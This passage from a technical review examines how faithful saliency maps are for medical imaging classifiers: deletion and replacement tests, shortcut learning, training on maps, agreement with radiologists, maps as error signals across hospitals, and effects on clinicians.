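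The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which an object is on either the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, deletion leaves a blank patch there, and the retrained network reads the answer from the position of the patch. They express the problem in terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If C is the class, M the shape of the deleted area and x′ the altered image, then

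I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the shape, and the third is the part of the second that can't be recovered from the altered image. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contain no class information and the shape contains one bit. A blank patch reveals the shape completely, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the replacement hid the patch perfectly, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

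ROAD (remove and debias) fills each deleted pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that hiding the deletions this way made retraining the classifier unnecessary, which saved up to 99% of the computation. It also made the ranking of saliency methods depend less on whether the most or the least salient pixels were deleted first.

Interpolation introduces its own bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurred maps. One likely reason is that blurred maps highlight solid patches, and removing a patch hides more than removing the scattered pixels of a speckled map, whose neighbours still show what was there. A coarse class activation map could then score better than a more detailed map just because its highlighted pixels are adjacent.

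Jaheen used ROAD on mammograms, replacing between 1% and 20% of the breast. In 94% to 99% of images, replacing the most salient pixels first lowered the malignancy score more than replacing the least salient first. This test is easy to pass, because the least salient pixels may include plain fat that no classifier would need. Running the same test on a map of conspicuous spots, made without a classifier, would show how much of the result requires a saliency method.

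### Replacing one region

A researcher who only wants to know whether a classifier relies on a tumour doesn't need to rank every pixel. Jaheen's test of lesion reliance, which gave lower values in dense breasts, replaces the lesion and a 5 mm margin with values filled in from the surrounding tissue, then does the same to as many as five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast:

reliance = (fall in score when the lesion is replaced) − (average fall for the other regions)

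If replacing the lesion lowers the logit by 1.2 and replacing the other regions lowers it by 0.1 on average, the classifier's reliance on the lesion is 1.1. The subtraction removes the effect of editing the image itself, provided the fill looks equally natural in both places. Because the test doesn't use a saliency map, its results can be used to check one.

Replacing a suspect region with ordinary tissue suits tumours better than Alzheimer's disease. A tumour is extra tissue, so ordinary tissue can plausibly take its place. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and undoing that means enlarging it and narrowing the fluid spaces around it. Smoothing over the hippocampus would create a brain that no patient has. A small fall in score is also hard to interpret, because the network may use two regions that are each sufficient alone. Replacing either one would then change the score little,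 and only replacing both would show that the network relies on them.

Better replacements don't solve the problem of suppressor variables. In the earlier two-channel example, where channel 2 only cancels noise, one person had values of 0.5 in both channels and a score of 1.5. Setting channel 2 to its average of zero lowers the score to 0.5, while doing the same to channel 1 lowers it only to 1. Channel 2 would still look more important even with a perfectly natural replacement. Retraining doesn't help either, because even the best classifier is less accurate without channel 2.

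Hooker and colleagues' demonstration seems to contain the same effect. They made data with 16 features that all shared one source of noise, and only four carried information about the label. When they deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, which they took as evidence that tests without retraining are unreliable. But a model can use those 12 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the original model may have relied on them. Retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features began to go, presumably because those four were enough to cancel the noise on their own. ROAR therefore measures which features the others cannot replace. A claim about what a particular classifier uses needs a test without retraining, even though that test will count suppressors as important.

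### Shortcuts inside the anatomy

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers on radiographs of patients from one source and healthy people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such classifiers did very well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps often marked text and the edges of the image. Shortcuts like these are relatively easy to spot because no doctor would look for pneumonia outside the lungs.

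A shortcut that lies in the relevant organ is harder to recognise. Tinauer and colleagues tested for one by changing every scan and retraining, as ROAR does, but they based the changes on a hypothesis about the brain instead of a saliency map. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They made eight versions of each scan, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or reduced to black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. They trained the same small 3D network up to 30 times on each version and made maps by relevance propagation. The last two columns compare each version's maps with those from skull-stripped greyscale scans.

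| Version of the scan | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped | Map correlation, whole head | Map correlation, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | 1 |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

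The maps from skull-stripped scans followed the contour of the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues call the classifier's reliance on this contour a shortcut. In the maps for black-and-white scans, the ventricles also appeared at the middle threshold and above.

The accuracies show that a network can do well without any contrast between grey and white matter, but not that the network trained on greyscale scans ignored that contrast, since each version of the scans had its own network. The maps provide some evidence on this point. Removing the contrast but keeping the skull-stripping left the maps fairly similar (correlation 0.58), while keeping the contrast and restoring the skull changed them almost completely (0.13). However, Siegel and colleagues suspected that common rules for relevance propagation exaggerate sharp borders, which would make maps of any skull-stripped scans look alike.

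It is debatable whether the contour is a shortcut, because its position reflects real shrinkage but the software creates the sharp edge between tissue and empty space. A faithful map marks the same voxels whether the network relies on the position or the sharpness. To tell which it relies on, a researcher could move the edge of each brain mask outwards by one voxel, leave the tissue unchanged, and run the original network on the altered scans. A substantial change in the scores would mean that the network depends on how the software draws the edge, and it might then fail at a hospital that uses different software.

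The brain tumour dataset mentioned earlier, in which information outside the tumour reveals its type, has a similar problem. It contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour, which a network has to tell apart. According to *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, the clues outside the tumour include the choice of slice and the anatomy visible in it. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a network could recognise them from the level of the slice without looking at the tumour. An ordinary network classified 95% of the pituitary slices correctly, but its Grad-CAM maps peaked inside the tumour in only 7% of them and placed 3% of their total saliency there. If the maps are right, the network used the anatomy around the tumour as a shortcut, but they could be wrong, so these numbers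 don't prove that it ignored the tumour.

### Training a network to mark the anatomy

Some researchers try to prevent shortcuts by making the saliency map part of the training. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, outline the relevant anatomy with a pretrained segmentation model, then add a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = max(0, mean saliency in the background − mean saliency in the anatomy)

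The penalty is zero as long as the anatomy is at least as bright as the background in the Grad-CAM map, so the network can still use the background. Hossain and colleagues report higher classification accuracy on eight medical datasets. They judge the network's focus mainly by looking at Grad-CAM maps, which the penalty also acts on during training.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also measured faithfulness. Their method always rewards saliency inside an object's outline and penalises it outside. They trained six types of network on breast ultrasound images and on photographs of pets and flowers. For the vision transformer, the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the breast lesions (intersection over union) rose from 4% with ordinary training to 44% with their method. Averaged over all the networks and datasets, the area under the deletion curve was 13.6% lower than with ordinary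 training, and the area under the insertion curve was 6.4% higher. The larger figures in the paper's main text, 39% and 35%, come from a comparison with networks trained to match rough, often wrong outlines from CLIP.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, published in October 2026, five months after *CAMAL*, found no such consistent improvement. The study used a training method that never sees the tumour outlines. It only encourages the map to move with the image, so that flipping a scan flips its map. These are the averages over five splits of the brain tumour dataset:

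| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Map peaks inside the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Area when removing whole segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, while one measure of faithfulness improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the typical variation between the splits, so the study is better evidence that localisation and faithfulness do not always change together than that faithfulness failed to improve.

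The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *CAMAL* trained on the outlines themselves and changed the maps far more. In the brain tumour dataset, other parts of the slice predict the answer, so a network has little need to depend on the tumour. Both papers also compare deletion curves from different networks, which is risky because one network may be more sensitive to missing pixels in general. *CAMAL* replaced deleted pixels with zeros, and if its training increased that sensitivity, its networks' curves would fall faster even with equally good maps. Comparing each network's curve with its own curve for random deletion would correct for this. A better test would replace the tumour or object itself in the images given to both networks and compare how far their scores fall, which avoids using a map to choose the pixels.

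If a network was trained to make its saliency map match anatomy, a match is weaker evidence of what the network relies on. The network can learn to use the lesion, but it can also learn to record evidence from elsewhere in the image at the lesion's position. Each cell in the last layer responds to a wide area of the image, so a network could detect a text label in the corner and record the result in a cell that lies over the lesion. In a network that ends in global average pooling, the score doesn't depend on which cell holds the result. The class activation map would then mark the lesion while the prediction still depended on the label. The altered chest radiograph classifiers described earlier show that maps can move this far with almost no effect on accuracy.

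Training a network on its saliency map can make a matching map much weaker evidence that the network uses the lesion. Suppose a network is equally likely to use the lesion or a shortcut, and that without this training, 80% of networks that use the lesion have a matching map, compared with 20% of those that use a shortcut. A match then raises the probability that a network uses the lesion from 50% to 80%. If the training raises the match rates to 95% and 85%, a match raises that probability only from 50% to 53%. The training may also have made more networks use the lesion, which would justify a higher starting probability, but showing this requires a test that wasn't part of the training, such as replacing the lesion or testing the network at another hospital.

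### Editing a finding out of a radiograph

Image generators can now replace a diseased area with realistic healthy tissue, which removes much of the objection that altered images look unnatural. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used one to build a test for saliency methods. They studied six models that answer written questions about images, not plain classifiers. Each question asked whether a radiograph showed a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung, that an expert had already marked with a box. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

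1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. The answer changes when the generator removes the finding from the box.
3. The answer stays the same when the generator edits the area outside the box instead.

Between about 1.5% and 20% of the questions passed every check, depending on the model and dataset. Most correct answers failed the second or third check. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of questions correctly, but only 3% of all questions passed every check.

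Every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model that always answers yes would answer every question correctly and never change its answer. This could explain the results more simply than the models mostly using shortcuts. The generator may also have left traces of the finding, or the finding may have had visible effects outside the box.

For the questions that remained, the box is a better reference than an ordinary expert annotation because the model's answer demonstrably depends on something inside it. Xiong and colleagues made maps with 11 existing methods, converted them to boxes and measured their intersection over union with the experts' boxes. The table shows some of the results for direct yes-or-no answers on the three datasets.

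| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

The fifth method's scores come from marking almost the whole image. Its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the area experts marked on every dataset, and its precision equalled its overlap, as it would for a box around the whole image. Its scores can therefore serve as a baseline for a map with no information. None of the first four methods beats that baseline on ImaGenome, and only occlusion clearly beats it on VinDR-CXR.

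Part of the failure came from the scoring. Xiong and colleagues turned the top 10% of each map's nonzero values into boxes, but the experts' boxes were often much larger. Choosing a better threshold on separate images raised the average overlap from 13% to 26% for Integrated Gradients and from 20% to 26% for occlusion. However, marking the whole image would also give an average overlap of about 26%, so even the tuned maps added little by this measure.

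MedFocus, the paper's own method, divides the chest into 11 anatomical regions, blacks out each region or matching left-and-right pair, and marks the one whose removal most lowers the probability of the original answer. This is in effect occlusion with anatomically shaped windows. Blacking out the chosen region lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for an area of the same size elsewhere, so the drop isn't merely a reaction to having part of the image blacked out. The method has an advantage when the experts' boxes cover large structures such as a lung, but it scores low on VinDR-CXR because whole regions fit small findings poorly.

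The editing test shows that the classifier's answer depends on the contents of the box, but the box may contain more than the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest. If the generator redraws the whole area, the tube can vanish along with the collapse, and a model that relies on the tube would change its answer just as a model that relies on the collapse would. To tell these models apart, the researcher would need two more edits, one that removes only the tube and one that removes only the collapse.

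## Whether maps match radiologists and whether a match signals a correct prediction

A doctor who uses a classifier typically sees its answer with a saliency map beside it. If the bright area covers something that looks like disease, the doctor may conclude that the answer is right. This conclusion is sound only if maps match the visible disease more often when the classifier is right than when it is wrong. Chest radiographs are well suited to testing this because several public collections include radiologists' markings.

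### How closely maps match radiologists' markings

The most widely used reference is CheXlocalize, a 2022 collection of radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same findings separately, so researchers could score both the saliency maps and the second group of radiologists against the first group's outlines. Of the seven saliency methods they tested, Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 24% lower than the second group's. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose peak lay inside the outline, was 29% lower.

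The maps did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, the maps' overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. Chance explains part of this pattern, because a random peak is more likely to land in a large outline, but the gap between maps and radiologists also grew as findings got smaller. The network detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices accurately, with an AUC of 0.97, but the Grad-CAM peak landed on the device only 36% of the time.

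The radiologists' outlines also differed. Qiu found that the second group typically marked an area only 68% as large as the first group did. On two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines better than the second group did.

According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Arun and colleagues similarly concluded in 2021 that saliency maps need more scrutiny before doctors rely on them. They had applied eight saliency methods to networks that detect pneumonia and collapsed lungs. Chapagai and colleagues cite this study and a later one as evidence that several methods fail tests of localisation, robustness and repeatability (whether retraining a network produces a similar map).

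A low score could mean that the map is wrong or that the network relies on something other than the area radiologists marked. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that makes it easier to tell which. The network cuts a radiograph into 64 patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores. Because the patches exchange no information, their scores show exactly how much each contributed. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one (AUC of 0.907 versus 0.908 on the ten findings). The table shows hit rates on CheXlocalize for some of the findings and the average over all ten.

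| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM, ordinary network | Patch scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Collapsed lung | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Lung lesion | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Support devices | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Average of ten findings | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The patch scores beat Grad-CAM on average, although the figures for collapsed lungs and lung lesions come from few cases. The patch scores still missed the outline about half the time. Some of these misses must come from the size of the patches, each an eighth of the image wide. Others probably reflect a real difference between the network and a radiologist. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that radiologists mark the whole enlarged heart, whereas a network may need only its edge.

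A map can score well without reflecting the classifier at all. Qiu made maps with a network trained without diagnoses, which compared each patch of a radiograph with the corresponding patch in 1,000 others and marked the unusual ones. These maps reached the required overlap with radiologists' boxes for 50% of findings, compared with 48% for class activation maps and 53% for Grad-CAM. Multiplying Qiu's maps by class activation maps raised the figure to 60%, but the combined maps agreed least with an occlusion test of what the classifier used.

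Results on three-dimensional scans vary widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 maps from a 3D ResNet. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM peaks fell on the lesion in 91% of lung CT images.

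### Models trained on images and text

Many newer systems learn from radiographs paired with written reports, and can look for a finding described in words. *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven such models on seven datasets with 36 findings. The best, CARZero, had an average hit rate of 33% on CheXlocalize and 62% on ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). CLIP, which had learned from ordinary pictures, scored 3% and 7%.

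Across the seven models, those that recognised findings more accurately also located them better, with classification accuracy explaining 92% of the variation in hit rate. Because this compares different models rather than one model's right and wrong answers, it doesn't establish that a good map signals a correct answer. Hit rates also differed greatly between findings, which the 92% figure doesn't show. On ChestX-ray14, CARZero's peak hit 99% of enlarged hearts but only 24% of nodules, and Qiu's controls showed that a fixed box can locate an enlarged heart on those images.

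*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied models that answer written questions about radiographs. No saliency method tested on these models placed more than 22% of its saliency inside radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM placed 21% there on an ordinary chest radiograph classifier, so the low figure is weaker evidence against these models than it may seem. The paper's occlusion test is stronger evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch of the image in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the patch's attention. For three versions of Google's medical model MedGemma, the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. On another dataset it was slightly positive, at about 0.06.

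In the original MedGemma, 15% of the occlusion effect lay inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 9% of the attention. The attention map therefore understated how much the model used the marked area. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time, so a map of the image could have explained little about its answers.

Users can also ask such a model to state where the finding is. In Gosai and Kavishwar's *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), GPT-5 located findings correctly 50% of the time and MedGemma 18%, compared with 60% for a specialised convolutional network and 80% for radiologists. These figures date quickly, and Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 35% improvement in overlap when the model locates anatomy. A stated location can help a reader find the lesion, but it is a second output and may not show what produced the diagnosis.

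### Testing maps as an error signal at three sites

A map that misses the radiologist's outline could still be useful if wrong predictions tended to have more unusual maps than correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 study. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs, then applied both to new radiographs from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of a radiograph with a possible finding as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network.

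On 520 findings from Stanford, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

A network flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold the researchers had set on NIH images. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the site and the network. The researchers outlined the lungs and heart on each radiograph, added a margin and measured the enrichment of the Grad-CAM map inside that area. They then used AUC to measure how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

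They compared enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. They also fitted an error detector on NIH images that combined confidence with the agreement between predictions for each radiograph and its mirror image. They then checked whether adding enrichment improved the detector.

| Site | Confidence alone, convolutional | Enrichment alone, convolutional | Change from adding enrichment, convolutional | Enrichment alone, transformer | Change from adding enrichment, transformer |
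|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to useless at NIH and Stanford. Adding it to the detector produced no meaningful gain anywhere, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. There were far fewer flags than decisions (only 480 flags at Stanford for the convolutional network), but the intervals already account for the small number of flags.

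Enrichment clearly helped to identify the convolutional network's correct flags only in Hanoi, which was also where the combined detector's performance fell most. The detector had learned to treat more concentrated maps as a sign of error because, at NIH, flags with such maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, given the same confidence. In Hanoi, they were more likely to be right. Two other saliency methods, LIME and SHAP, showed a similar change between the sites, so Grad-CAM wasn't the cause.

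A different mix of findings could produce such a reversal even if maps carry no information about any single finding. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and flags for a thickened lung lining always have diffuse ones. At one hospital, 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the lining flags are correct, so flags with concentrated maps are correct less often. At another, the figures are 60% and 20%, so flags with concentrated maps are correct more often. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal arose this way, because within individual findings enrichment was typically close to chance at both sites. The NIH labels, which software extracted from written reports, also contain errors.

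Retraining the detector on local cases gave enrichment the right sign in Hanoi but didn't significantly improve the detection of wrong flags. It did help find diseases the convolutional network had missed, raising the score by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi. A missed disease often leaves a concentrated patch of evidence that is too weak to pass the threshold. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to use this signal.

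The main limitation is that enrichment was measured over the whole chest. More than 97% of the convolutional network's flags had an enrichment above 1, so nearly every map passed this basic check. A narrower region, such as the heart when the flag is for an enlarged heart, might better separate correct flags from incorrect ones. A nodule can be anywhere in the lungs, so a hospital has no narrower region to use unless someone has already found the nodule.

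### Why a confident false positive also lights up the chest

A class activation map distributes the class score over the image, so a confident false positive must have strong evidence somewhere on its map. That evidence usually lies in the chest because the network has learned to respond to patterns that occur there. For example, an old scar or a blood vessel seen end-on can look like a nodule. If the network classifies it as one, a faithful map marks a spot inside the lung where a radiologist would expect a nodule.

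The map would look suspicious if the network had relied on a text label in the corner, but it looks normal when the network has found the right kind of place and misread the tissue. In the three-site study, the convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags. Enrichment was nearly unrelated to confidence, so it could have added information about errors that confidence does not provide. The transformer's maps were no better at revealing wrong flags, even though the transformer has no pooling layer and its maps need not add up to the score.

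In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined false positives. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks on radiographs from the Hanoi collection. In one kind of false positive, the network named the wrong disease but the map highlighted an area that was abnormal. The saliency there exceeded the chance level by 9.8%. A reader who checked only whether the highlighted area was diseased would have approved these wrong diagnoses.

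They also found that some maps marked the disease when the network had missed it. This happened in 51% of one transformer's misses, including every enlarged heart it missed. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a similar case in which the map overlapped a cancer, but the classifier gave the image a cancer probability of only 0.087.

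In Zain and colleagues' study, at most 15% of the saliency fell inside the boxes, even for correct predictions. One of the three networks also narrowly failed a weight randomisation test. These weaknesses make the maps less trustworthy as explanations, but a reader in a hospital would see maps with the same weaknesses.

### How maps affect clinicians

Radiologists readily follow AI suggestions, even wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. To be useful, a saliency map would have to make radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

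A University of Michigan team tested how AI explanations affect clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest radiographs. Without AI help, their accuracy was about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model significantly lowered accuracy, and the explanations did not prevent this.

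Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence on the question. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so radiologists might have done better. But doctors outside radiology are among those most likely to need help reading a radiograph.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students. On a five-point scale, participants rated heatmaps less understandable (2.7) than a diagnosis with no explanation (3.2) or with a box around the disease (3.7). They also made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. However, they saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each type of explanation, so the difficulty of those images could account for the result.

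An implausible map can also lead readers to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a cancer that the AI recognised but readers had taken for a benign lump. Seven of the eight readers thought the map focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their benign diagnosis. The researchers chose this case because it was controversial, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

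In two studies, doctors performed better with saliency maps, but neither study establishes that the maps add a benefit beyond the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In the lung CT study mentioned earlier, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps. They had already read the same scans without the maps, and no comparison group read them twice without maps, so the second look alone may have helped. The maps could also have helped only by revealing what the AI had found.

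### The case for showing maps anyway

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called heatmaps and confidence levels the most essential features of an AI decision support system. One said the heatmap helped boost their confidence, but greater confidence is harmful when the prediction is wrong and the map looks normal.

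A better argument is that maps can expose gross errors, such as a classifier that relies on a label outside the body or on medical equipment. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention maps from a chest radiograph model and found 54% acceptable. Another 27% missed the disease entirely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other hardware. Wienholt and colleagues show a radiograph on which the network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung. Their patch scores and three other kinds of map all highlighted the chest tube used to treat the condition.

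These examples support showing maps to developers, who can look at hundreds of them and test a suspicion with an experiment. They give weaker support for showing a map with every diagnosis. Most of the hardware lies over the chest, so a check for saliency outside the body would miss it. In the three-site study, fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had less saliency in the chest than a uniform map would, so there were few gross errors of that kind to catch. For the transformer, the share was between 21% and 51%, so a warning based on this measure would have gone off often without separating wrong flags from correct ones.

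The network's confidence was a better guide than enrichment to whether a flag was correct. In Hanoi, 43% of the convolutional network's flags were correct. Keeping only the more confident half raised this to 58%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised it to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment lowered the share of correct flags from 36% to 35%. A hospital with its own labelled cases can also use them to adjust the thresholds. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, although it ranked patients with and without the condition fairly well (AUC of 0.83).

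A map may still be useful for directing a reader to a spot worth a second look, as long as the reader then judges the tissue itself and doesn't treat the bright colour as evidence. A randomised trial could test whether readers can do this. Every reader would see the classifier's answer and its confidence, half would also see the map, and the cases would include enough wrong answers to measure whether the map helps readers reject them.
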